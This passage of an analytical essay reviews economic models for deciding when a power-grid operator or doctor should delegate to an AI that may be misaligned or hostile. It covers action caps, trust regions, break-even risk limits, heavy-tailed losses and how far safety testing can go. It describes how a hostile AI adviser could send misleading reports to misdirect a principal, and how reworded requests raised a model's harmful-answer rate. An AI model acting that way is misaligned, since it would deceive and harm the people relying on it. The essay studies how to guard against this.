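The best single cap is 0.87 when k is 1, 0.84 when k is 2 and 0.77 when k is 4. As k grows, the best cap approaches 0.6, which is the cap the operator would choose if she were sure the bias was 0.4. An operator with a steep loss should therefore set the cap largely for the worst AI she thinks possible.

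### Rules for an operator who knows even less

Even if the operator knows which action the AI would like best, she may not know what it will do when she forbids that action. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) studies a principal who judges each set of permitted actions by the worst outcome that the agent's unknown preferences could produce. It finds that the best sets are convex for broad classes of such uncertainty. A convex set has no holes or dents, and when actions lie on a single scale, it is an interval. If the set has a hole, an agent that wants an action inside it may choose whichever edge of the hole is worse for the principal.

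When actions vary in more than one dimension, this uncertainty can justify giving the AI more freedom. An example in Alonso, Gan and Hu's 2025 slides for *Robust Delegation* can be pictured as sending a mobile generator from a depot in the middle of a circular region. The AI wants to send it all the way to the fault. The operator agrees about the direction but wants it to go only 80% of the way. If she knew the AI would pick the permitted spot nearest the fault, she would keep the generator within about two thirds of the region's radius. But if she doesn't know how the AI trades distance against direction, that limit might lead it to send the generator the wrong way. In the worst case, she does better with no limit. If she wanted the generator to go less than halfway, she should keep it at the depot.

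The same slides show that giving the AI complete freedom is best if the two parties agree on enough dimensions of the decision. With quadratic loss and evenly spread states, having more than 12 dimensions of agreement for each dimension of conflict guarantees this. When k is 4, the guarantee requires more than 80. These results assume a good deal of knowledge about what the AI wants most, so they offer little reassurance about an AI whose preferred action in an emergency might be disastrous.

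The operator may also be unsure how often each state occurs. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, note that Alonso and colleagues' result for convex sets still holds when these probabilities are completely unknown. They also consider an agent that makes several decisions when the principal doesn't know how the states are related. If the preferences are quadratic and similar across the decisions, she gains nothing by linking the decisions, for instance through a shared budget.

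Jia considers a principal who knows only the average state and wants the best guarantee against every distribution of states with that average. The principal's best rule is to announce a distribution of caps, draw one at random, show it to the agent and let the agent choose freely below it. Any fixed cap does badly under some distribution of states, and randomizing hedges against this. A larger bias makes the caps lower and more variable.

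But Jia's proof assumes a constant bias and quadratic loss, under which only the average and variance of the action matter. A steeper loss would penalize the extra variation more, so a lottery might not still be best for catastrophic mistakes. It would also be hard to explain after an accident that the safety limit had been set high by chance.

For any bias up to 0.5, if the principal doesn't even know the average, a fixed limit on the AI's actions gives her no better guarantee than complete freedom. *Delegation without Priors* proves this under quadratic loss and finds that the best random rule has a fixed default action, a gap above it and sometimes a range of higher actions whose ends are random. At a bias of 0.5, this rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.17. At 0.1, it reduces the loss by only about 0.01 per cent, which seems too little to justify using it.

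### Where caps fail

A cap helps only if the catastrophic actions lie at one end of a scale. Some large turbines vibrate dangerously at certain speeds in the middle of their range, so a safe rule has to forbid those speeds and permit the ones above and below. Many other choices have no scale. Cutting off a hospital may involve no more power than cutting off a warehouse, so a limit on gigawatts doesn't distinguish between them. The operator can forbid particular actions by name, but only those she has thought of. Limits on single actions also miss harmful sequences. For example, an AI that is allowed to disconnect 10% of demand at a time can disconnect all of it in ten steps.

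Caps also fail when they forbid the right action. Suppose the operator estimates from her records that the right cut is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. The AI's bias is 0.1, so she sets the cap at 0.5. Then an unprecedented failure requires a cut of 0.95. The AI can cut only 0.5, so the quadratic loss is 0.2025, about twenty times the loss without the cap.

On ordinary days the cap reduces her loss by about 0.0022 per decision. It does more harm than good if such failures occur more often than about once in 90 decisions, or about once in 1,500 when k is 4. A steeper loss therefore leaves much less room for error about which states are possible. The problem is worse on a real grid, because the dangerous mistake there is cutting too little.

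If the size of emergencies follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the average excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises and eventually exceeds any fixed bias. Beyond that point, raising the cap always reduces the expected loss under quadratic loss. The operator could instead keep a low cap and lift it in emergencies, if somebody can recognise an emergency in time.

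## Deciding when the AI may be misaligned

Steeper losses favoured delegation in most of the earlier examples because the large mistakes came from the operator's ignorance. They can favour advice instead when the extreme loss comes from the AI, as in the example with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large bias towards danger. A system that cuts slightly too much power on ordinary days might, in a rare situation, pursue an aim its developers never intended and throw switches that destroy transformers across the region.

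### How small the risk has to be

A simple calculation based on the grid example shows how unlikely this has to be before delegation makes sense. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

Let ε be the chance, in any one decision, that the AI picks an action that costs L. If the AI only advises, it recommends that action, and the operator follows the recommendation with probability q. Let A and D be her ordinary expected losses under advice and delegation. Ignoring terms too small to matter, her total expected loss is D + εL under delegation and A + εqL under advice. Delegation is better only if

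ε < (A − D) / ((1 − q)L).

When the AI's ordinary bias is 0.1, A is 0.0308 and D is 0.01. The worst ordinary mistake, disconnecting everybody when nobody needed it, has a quadratic loss of 1. Suppose the disaster is a thousand times worse, so L is 1,000. If the operator would always refuse the disastrous recommendation, q is 0, and she should delegate only if ε is below about 2 in 100,000. If she would approve it nine times in ten, the limit rises to about 2 in 10,000. If she would always approve it, her review would not prevent the disaster, and she should delegate whatever ε is. Only experiments can establish how often people approve bad recommendations from AI agents.

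The limit is so low because the operator has little to gain from delegating. She loses 0.0833 per decision when she decides with no information, so even perfect information can't reduce her loss by more than that. L has no upper bound, and if it is ten times as large, the tolerable ε is a tenth as large.

The limit is stricter for an AI that behaves better on ordinary days, because a nearly unbiased AI is also a good adviser and the operator gains less by handing over the decision. With a bias of 0.01, the expected loss on ordinary days is 0.0033 under advice and 0.0001 under delegation, so the limit at q = 0 falls to about 3 in a million.

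The size of L matters much less if the operator could cause the same disaster herself. Suppose she is slow enough that she lets the transformers burn with probability δ even when the AI's advice is sound, and that a well-behaved AI in charge would have saved them. Her loss under advice rises by δL, and the condition becomes

ε < δ/(1 − q) + (A − D) / ((1 − q)L).

When L is very large, the last term is close to zero. She should then compare ε(1 − q), the chance that the AI causes a disaster she would have stopped, with δ, the chance that she causes one by keeping the decision. If she causes a disaster this way once in 10,000 decisions and q is 0, she should delegate as long as ε is below about 1.2 in 10,000, six times the earlier limit. The size of the disaster alone is no reason to prefer the human when either party can cause it.

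All this applies only to disastrous actions the AI can take. If a cap on the switches prevents such actions, the operator can leave them out of the comparison.

### Delegating only some of the cases

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a principal who can use an AI for some cases and not others, such as a doctor deciding which patients should get a risky treatment. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0. The doctor sorts her patients into groups, such as age bands, and knows from past data what share of each group would benefit, but not which individuals would. The AI knows how the patients' other data relate to the outcome. It either shares her aims completely or tries to do her as much harm as possible, and she can't tell which.

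She can protect herself by fixing the treatment rate (the share of patients who get the treatment) for each group and letting the AI pick the individuals. She can also limit the AI's inputs, which in the model means choosing data that can never push a patient's apparent chance of success below some floor or above some ceiling.

For every combination of rates and limits, she calculates a best case and a worst case. In the best case the AI is aligned and the data turn out as favourably as the limits allow, and in the worst case the AI is hostile and the data turn out as unfavourably as they allow. She then picks the combination with the highest weighted average of the two, with weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

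Treatment rates alone can't improve this tradeoff. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted inputs, each unit of gain in the best case comes with a unit of loss in the worst case. Data that let an aligned AI find the patients who would benefit also let a hostile AI find the ones who wouldn't. A doctor should therefore ignore the AI if they put more than half the weight on the worst case, and use it fully if they put less than half on it.

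Limiting the AI's inputs can do better. Suppose 80 of the 180 patients in a group (4/9) would benefit from treatment, and the doctor has η = 5/8. If she gives the AI unrestricted data and lets it choose 80 patients to treat, all of them benefit in the best case and none do in the worst. Per patient in the group, that is a gain or loss of 4/9, and the weighted average is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody.

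Suppose instead that she gives the AI only data that can prove a patient will benefit but can never put the chance of success below one third. For example, a positive scan might show that the treatment will work, while a clear scan leaves a one-in-three chance that it would. She also reduces the number of treatments to 30. In the best case, the AI finds 30 patients who are certain to benefit. The remaining 50 who would have benefited are then exactly one third of the other 150 patients. In the worst case, only 10 of the 30 treatments succeed and 20 fail. The payoffs per patient are now 1/6 and −1/18, and the weighted average is 1/36. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so using the AI is worthwhile even though she puts most of the weight on the worst case.

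This is the best she can do in that group. More generally, when a treatment would fail for most of a group, she should let the AI see decisive evidence for treating and limit evidence that can identify patients the treatment would harm. When the treatment would help most of the group, she should do the opposite.

Fudenberg and Liang add two older groups to the example. Their formulas give the following cutoffs.

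| Age group | Share who would benefit | Weight η at which she starts to limit inputs | Weight η at which she stops using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

As the doctor gives more weight to the worst case, she takes the oldest patients away from the AI first and the youngest last. She leaves the AI with the cases whose outcomes were most uncertain to begin with, those with a success rate near one half.

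This is because the floor can't be higher than the group's average. In the youngest group the floor can be almost 4/9, so the worst a hostile AI can do is pick patients with about a 4/9 chance of success. That means a loss of about 1/9 per treatment, while an aligned AI could gain 1. Among the over-75s the floor can't exceed 1/10, so she could lose about 0.8 per treatment with a hostile AI. The same argument applies to withholding treatment from patients who are likely to benefit.

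These results depend on bounded, equal payoffs, where the doctor can lose at most 1 per patient. The paper also allows unequal payoffs. If the doctor loses L when a treatment fails, then without the AI the doctor should treat only when the chance of success exceeds L/(1 + L). When L is 1,000, this threshold is 99.9%.

The AI's role shrinks just as fast. If p is the share of a group who would benefit, and p is below one half, the argument about the floor implies that she should stop using the AI once η exceeds

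1 / ((1 − p)(1 + L)).

For the youngest group, this cutoff is 0.90 when L is 1 and 0.0018 when L is 1,000. As in the break-even formula, the tolerable weight on a hostile AI is roughly inversely proportional to L. Fudenberg and Liang leave out groups whose success rate lies between one half and the new threshold. When L is 1,000, this excludes many groups, including any with a 90% success rate.

An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), studies a setting closer to AI advice. The AI reports probabilities, and the principal treats everyone whose reported chance of success is at least one half. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit. A hostile AI could report a two-thirds chance of success for the 60% who would not, and zero for everyone else. This would agree with the principal's records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. She would treat the whole 60%, and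 every treatment would fail. If she fixed the treatment rate at 40% and let the AI choose the patients, it could misdirect treatment to only 40% of the population. The 2026 paper shows that she never does worse by fixing the rates than by acting on such reports.

So keeping the final decision can be worse than delegating it within limits. But the comparison assumes that the doctor believes any report that fits her records, and a more sceptical one would lose less.

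To limit the AI's inputs, she must also know how much the data could reveal, even though she doesn't know what they mean. That seems hard with a capable AI, which may infer a lot from data that look harmless. Fudenberg and Liang describe their limits as abstract and suggest deriving realistic ones from the statistical properties of the data. They also leave partial alignment for future work.

### Advice from an adviser that may be hostile

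*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a sceptical principal who makes the decision herself and may have information of her own. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and honestly reports its belief about the state of the world. Otherwise it can report anything. The principal chooses the decision rule that does best against the most damaging reports a misaligned adviser could send.

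Dworczak and Smolin prove that her best rule always relies on a set of reports they call the trust region. She takes any report inside the region at face value and combines it with her own information. If a report falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's edge, choosing the one that would serve her best if the original report were true.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a power line will fail in the next hour, the report is a probability, and the trust region is a range around the probability she started with. If the range runs from 24% to 76%, she treats a report of 95% as 76%.

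Suppose she starts at 50%, her loss is quadratic, and an honest adviser's reports are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. A formula in the paper then gives these ranges.

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 99.9% | 3% to 97% |

Even if a decision-maker is 99% sure that her AI adviser is aligned, she should treat a reported probability of 99.9% as 92%. An honest adviser seldom holds such an extreme belief, but a hostile one would send extreme reports if she acted on them, because they would move her furthest from the truth.

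The range also depends on which mistakes are worse. If being unprepared for a failure is worse than preparing for one that never comes, the range shifts upwards. She then accepts stronger warnings at face value and starts discounting reassuring reports sooner. Because she was already acting as if a failure were likely, another warning changes her behaviour less, so a liar has less to exploit.

Unlike delegation, this rule doesn't require the operator to commit in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that when there are finitely many possible reports, she can always imagine a strategy for the hostile adviser that makes following the rule her best response to whatever report she has just heard.

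They also ask how likely alignment must be for the adviser to be worth hearing. If any information would help the principal, a probability above one half is always enough. For a yes-or-no question it is also necessary, but when there are many possible states the threshold can be as low as one divided by their number. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten places and the adviser knows where it is. If the probability that the adviser is aligned is above one in ten, the place it names has a better than one-in-ten chance of being right, whatever a hostile adviser does, so the report is informative even when the adviser is probably hostile.

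This encouraging result doesn't hold when the principal has only two actions to choose from. If she has no information of her own, she should generally either follow every recommendation or ignore them all. She should follow the adviser only if the probability that it is aligned exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the larger of two totals divided by their sum. The first total is the expected gains from acting in the situations where acting is right, and the second is the expected losses from acting in the situations where it is wrong.

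Suppose the operator must decide whether to shut down a power station permanently. Half the time a shutdown is right and gains 1, and half the time it is wrong and loses 1,000. The threshold is then 1,000/1,001, so she should follow the adviser only if the chance that it is hostile is below about 1 in 1,000. If failing to shut down when necessary also meant a loss of about 1,000, the threshold would fall to about one half. Here too, extreme stakes require extreme confidence in the AI only when one mistake is much worse than the other.

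Dworczak and Smolin are cautiously optimistic about AI in high-stakes decisions "provided that the human decision maker retains final authority over actions". But their model assumes that authority and doesn't compare it with delegation. If the operator has no information of her own, she could get the same protection by letting the AI act within limits that match the trust region. Her final say helps only when she knows things that the AI's report leaves out. Dworczak and Smolin suggest a similar guardrail, under which the AI controls decisions within an approved range and a person must sign off on anything more aggressive.

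### Trusting an AI with every decision or only with some

An operator could also ask whether to hand over a whole class of decisions before she knows which ones will come up. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish universal delegation, where she is willing to let the AI make any decision, from context-specific delegation, where she lets it make only certain kinds.

Universal delegation is extremely demanding even if the AI shares her values. A theorem from earlier work by Dorst and others shows that it is equivalent to "total trust". This means that, for every quantity and every t, if she learned only that the AI expected the quantity to be at least t, she would expect it to be at least t too.

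Their own theorem covers an AI whose values may differ from hers. If she would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must strictly prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of actions and every combination of beliefs and values that she thinks the AI might have.

The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that she should not delegate. Suppose one possible version of the AI would choose action b where she, knowing everything about that version, would choose a. In the constructed decision, a and b lead to the same result unless the AI is that version, so delegating can only hurt her. The construction requires that actions can be combined freely in this way and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. The theorem also assumes that an indifferent AI might choose either option and that some outcomes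 are better than others.

No realistic AI is likely to meet this standard, and few human experts would either. But the operator rarely faces every imaginable decision. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of someone who will be offered a bet on rain at odds she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The AI will say either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. She would disagree with some of its choices. For example, after saying 60%, it would refuse a bet worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 90%, while she would accept. Yet whatever odds she is offered, she never expects to do worse by letting the AI choose than by choosing without it.

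To decide on context-specific delegation, she lists the decisions that might come up, weights each by its probability, and adds up the expected losses from wrong choices. She should delegate if the AI's total is lower than her own. The break-even formula is this kind of calculation, with one rare and terrible choice added to many ordinary ones.

The AI may also face different decisions from a person, because it can do things that she can't. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach, and they count the gains from right choices as well as the losses from wrong ones. In their example, a person can open three boxes with uncertain contents, some of them negative. An AI with the same beliefs and values can open those three and two more whose contents are always positive. The person's gains exceed her losses by an average of 0.11 per box, and the AI's gains exceed its losses by 1.57 per box. The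 two extra boxes account for the whole difference.

They point out that reach can also make things worse. An AI that controls every switch in a region may prevent blackouts that no operator could, but it can also cause damage beyond what an operator could do. In the break-even formula, more reach may raise both A − D and L. The operator should therefore look for tasks in which the AI's extra reach is useful but could do little extra damage.

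### What planning for the worst case gives up

*Friend or Foe* and *Robust Trust* both protect the principal against the most harmful AI their assumptions allow. She therefore doesn't have to predict how an AI would go wrong. A rule that works against a hostile adviser also works against a confused one, or one that has learned a strange aim nobody thought of. This is useful because developers may have good reason to think that training sometimes fails but not know what a failure would look like.

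But under a rule based only on the worst case, evidence that the worst case is very unlikely makes no difference. A doctor who puts all the weight on the worst case never benefits from using the AI, however good its record. On the grid, suppose ε were one in a billion, with L at 1,000 and q at 0. The disaster would add 0.000001 to the expected loss from each decision. An operator who refused to delegate for that reason would give up 0.0208 each time, about 20,000 times as much.

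*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses using the same rule in public policy when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and mentions AI as a possible case. It says that eliminating the worst case is tempting, but has serious problems if it imposes high costs and risks, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. All of these problems could arise in deciding whether an AI should control the grid. An operator who rejects AI control because its dangers are unknown accepts the dangers of human delay, which may be just as unknown. If both arrangements could destroy the grid, their worst cases are equally bad and the rule favours neither.

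A critic who believes in maximising expected value would add that the weight on the worst case is a probability, and probably too high. Dworczak and Smolin interpret α as the chance that the AI is aligned, and treat every misaligned AI as hostile. Yet most misaligned systems might be wasteful or careless without tending towards the most destructive action. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the AI is misaligned, and only one in 100 misaligned systems would choose the disaster. Then ε is 1 in 100,000, which is below the limit of 2 in 100,000, so the operator should delegate. If she treated every misaligned AI as hostile, ε would be 1 in 1,000 and she would refuse.

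Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer a more constructive alternative, which is to minimise the expected loss over all the possible biases. In the uniform model with quadratic loss, the best single cap is

1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias).

If there is a 90% chance that the bias is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.4, this gives the cap of 0.84 found earlier. The cap reduces the expected loss from 0.025 under complete freedom to 0.0175.

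The cap also changes what she should want from AI developers. If the AI has complete freedom, lowering the squared average bias and lowering the variance by the same amount are equally valuable. With the best cap, Bergemann and colleagues find that improving either one makes improvements in the other more valuable. More uncertainty can help when the average bias is large, because the cap limits the worse versions of the AI while the better versions still use their freedom. For example, at an average bias of 0.31, more uncertainty helps once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.22.

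The weakness of the expected-value approach is that it depends on the probabilities of very rare events. The formula for the cap leaves out the AI that the operator has most reason to fear, because it holds only if no possible bias exceeds the cap and because a quadratic loss gives little weight to disasters. The break-even formula includes that AI, but with L at 1,000 and q at 0, she should delegate if ε is 1 in 100,000 and refuse if it is 1 in 10,000. She can rarely learn from ordinary testing which is closer to the truth. Given that uncertainty, she has good reason to keep the decision or block the dangerous actions if only the AI could cause the disaster. If her own delay could cause it too, she has to estimate that risk just as carefully before she can call keeping the decision the cautious choice.

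## Heavy-tailed losses and the limits of testing

The break-even calculation assumed a single disaster of known size, but real disasters vary in size. If the largest ones are common enough, the operator has no finite average loss to put into the formula. She also needs the probability of a disaster, which is hard to estimate from ordinary testing because disasters are so rare.

### Power-law tails

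A loss has a power-law tail if, above some minimum size m, the chance that it exceeds x is

(m/x)^α.

The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Each time x doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls to an eighth of its previous value if the exponent is 3, but only to a half if the exponent is 1.

If the exponent α is above 1, the average loss is finite, and the worst fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of all losses in the long run. The worst thousandth of cases therefore accounts for 1% of the total when α is 3 and 53% when α is 1.1. An operator who has seen 500 cases has a 61% chance of having seen none from that worst thousandth. If she has seen none and α is 1.1, her records will on average show less than half the true loss per case.

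If the exponent α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Suppose α and m are both 1. Losses between 1 and 2 then contribute 0.69 to the average. Losses between 2 and 4 are half as likely but twice as large, so they also contribute 0.69. Every later doubling adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

Squaring mistakes halves their tail exponent, so quadratic loss can turn a fairly heavy tail into an extreme one. If the operator's mistakes have a tail exponent of 1, the mistakes in 100 decisions will typically be about 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on down to 1. The losses are the squares of these, about 10,000, 2,500, 1,111, 625 and so on. The largest loss is about 10,000, and the other 99 add up to about 6,350.

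A grid can disconnect only a limited amount of demand, so the power law has to stop somewhere. That makes the average loss finite but unreliable. If the mistakes in this example can't exceed some maximum M, the expected quadratic loss is exactly M. If engineers double their guess for M, their estimate of the expected loss also doubles, even if they have observed nothing new.

### Whose mistakes have the heavy tail

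When the situations themselves are heavy-tailed, the less informed party makes the extreme mistakes. Suppose the right cut is at least one gigawatt and has a power-law tail. The expected quadratic loss of an operator with no information is 0.75 when the exponent is 3, about 17 when it is 2.1, and infinite when it is 2. A fully informed AI with a bias of 0.1 gigawatts loses 0.01 in every case.

Heavy-tailed losses remain a problem when the AI only gives advice. Ambrus and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with extreme states*, extend Crawford and Sobel's model to states with no upper limit. They find that fat tails always limit the number of useful messages, and that however small the adviser's bias, the operator's expected loss grows without limit as the tail gets heavier. One reason is that the top message has to cover every state above some threshold. If the tail exponent is 2 or less, those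 states have infinite variance, so the operator's expected loss is still infinite after she hears that message.

The comparison reverses if the AI's errors or aims have the heavy tail, because an operator who uses the AI only for advice can refuse its worst recommendations. But suppose the harm from the AI's bad recommendations has a tail exponent of 1, and she catches 99 in 100 of them regardless of size. She makes every large loss 100 times less likely, but the exponent is still 1 and her expected loss is still infinite. To make it finite, she has to catch a larger share of the worse recommendations, so being good at spotting ordinary slips isn't enough. For example, the exponent would rise to 2 if she let through only one in x of the recommendations that would cause a loss of x.

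If both arrangements have infinite expected losses, the operator can't rank them by expected loss, but she may still be able to compare how likely each makes large losses. Suppose that, for every large x, the chance of a loss above x is 1/x when the AI decides and 10/x when she does. Delegation is then better, because it makes a loss above each of those levels a tenth as likely. The choice is harder when one arrangement makes moderate disasters more likely and the other makes the worst ones more likely.

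### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that even ordinary distributions can lead to infinite averages once people account for the uncertainty in their estimate of how spread out the outcomes are. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman compares consumption today, which he sets at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and in his model its value is C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If Y is the logarithm of C, this value is exp(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. The amount people should give up today to secure one more unit in the future is proportional to the average of exp(−ηY).

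If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, that average is finite:

exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s. Suppose people estimate it from n past observations, using a prior proportional to s^(−k). A high k makes large values of s very improbable without ruling them out. To predict Y, they must average over every possible value of s. This turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail. As Y falls, exp(−ηY) grows faster than the power law shrinks, so the average of exp(−ηY) is infinite. More data raise the tail exponent, but no finite amount of data makes the tail normal.

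To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and ties it to λ, the value people place on avoiding catastrophe. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of current consumption when λ is 100 times current consumption per person, and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000 times. Under the theorem, the amount people should give up for a unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ rises, whatever the values of n and k. Any floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the floor, and nobody knows how to set it.

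The same argument applies to the operator with LINEX loss, which grows exponentially in the dangerous direction. When she knew her errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, a safety margin kept her expected loss finite. If she has to estimate the standard deviation from her own records, as Weitzman describes, her expected loss is infinite whatever margin she adds. An AI has the same problem if its developers estimated the spread of its errors from a finite number of tests. On a real grid, she could rule out dangerous mistakes by disconnecting every customer. The equivalent in climate policy, as Pindyck points out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), is to give up almost all of society's income to cut emissions.

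Nordhaus (2009) replies in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman himself allows an exception where there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited, for instance because the uncertainty affects only a small part of what a society owns. That exception probably covers most decisions about who should control one grid, because the most that can be lost is what depends on that grid. It less clearly covers an AI system that controls many grids at once.

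Pindyck objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption can become infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper bound, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can have a higher expected loss. Suppose a loss of 100 means losing everything, so any larger loss counts as 100. A power law with an exponent of 1 and a minimum of 1 then has an expected loss of 5.6. A thin-tailed exponential distribution with a mean of 30 has an expected loss of 28.9, because it makes losses in the tens far more common.

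Weitzman answers that the result now depends on an arbitrary bound. That answer is strong in climate policy, where people have to weigh a catastrophe against ordinary spending, but weaker when both the human and the AI could cause the catastrophe. Suppose each party's chance of causing a loss above x is c/x, with a different c for each, and any loss above B is counted as B. The expected loss is then c(1 + ln(B/c)). The party with the smaller c has the lower expected loss for any B the operator sets above both values of c. If only the AI could cause the catastrophe, B matters as much as L did in the break-even calculation.

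### Other ways to rank the options

An operator who distrusts expected loss has several alternatives. Suppose that when she decides with the AI's advice, she normally loses 5 but has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000. When the AI decides, she normally loses 1 but has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 3,000.

| Rule | Operator decides | AI decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 6.0 | 4.0 | AI |
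| Bounded utility: expected loss, with no loss counting for more than 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.0 | AI |
| Conditional value at risk: average of the worst 1% of cases | 105 | 301 | Operator |
| Limit on ruin: at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Operator |
| Minimax: smallest worst-case loss | 10,000 | 3,000 | AI |

Minimax, which sounds like the most cautious rule, favours the AI here because the operator's rare disaster is larger. Two of the other rules depend heavily on a number she chooses. If she averages over the worst 1 in 10,000 cases instead of the worst 1%, conditional value at risk also favours the AI, with an average loss of 3,000 against the operator's 10,000. If she defines ruin as a loss of 5,000 or more, the AI can't cause it. Both arrangements then meet the limit, and she would choose the AI for its lower expected loss.

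Some of these rules also fail when the expected loss is infinite. Averaging the worst 1% of cases fails because those cases include the whole tail, so their average is infinite too. Minimax can't rank two options whose worst cases are both infinite. Bounded utility and a limit on ruin still work. The limit on ruin seems more practical, because it depends on one probability that the operator can try to measure. But she should apply it to the whole period of use, because a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin per decision becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 decisions.

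Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators likewise set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system publicly and in advance. It stresses that choosing this rate is a value judgment that engineers cannot calculate, and that aviation experts reached theirs through decades of deliberation.

### What a clean record proves

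If a system fails each trial with probability p, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that an AI meets the break-even limit of 2.08 in 100,000, testers need about 144,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 228,000 trials in all. For a disaster ten times as bad, they need 1.44 million trials without a failure.

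Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the failure rates demanded of life-critical software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers need about three billion runs without a failure to establish a rate of one in a billion. If each run took an hour, one machine would need about 340,000 years. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016 and found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

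Public safety tests for AI models are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of test questions, the largest with 2,100. A perfect score on that set shows only that the failure rate is below 0.14%, a bound nearly 70 times the break-even limit. Kaur argues that such tests are still useful for common harms. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, 299 questions give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

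The trials also have to be independent, and test questions often aren't, because question writers produce many variants of the same template. Under an approximation Kaur gives, testers need 3.4 times as many questions if each template has 25 variants and the correlation between the variants' results is 0.1. That raises the 144,000 trials to about 490,000.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

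Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures with less testing. Most use the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times.

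To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, then the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of this size from only 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers.

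In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst question will be when a model receives far more questions than its testers tried. They estimate the probability of harm for each test question, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk.

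Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has yet seen, but it may not be enough to settle who should decide. With an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the true rate could be 1 in 10,000, and the break-even limit lies between the two.

These methods estimate harms that the testers already know how to recognise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. On records of real coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. That is far above 2 in 100,000, and the limit counts a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one. Li and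 colleagues point out that if harm has no upper bound, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm, because an event too rare to detect could still cause unlimited harm. Weitzman made a similar argument about climate damage.

### When testing differs from use

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose an AI always responds disastrously to a fault that occurs in one in a million simulated emergencies but one in 100 real ones. The AI has an 87% chance of passing all 144,000 trials, yet its failure rate in use is about 480 times the break-even limit. Li and colleagues can correct for such differences if testers know how much more common each kind of case is in use than in testing, but nobody knows that for an unprecedented emergency.

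Small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the system being tested. With one rewording, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

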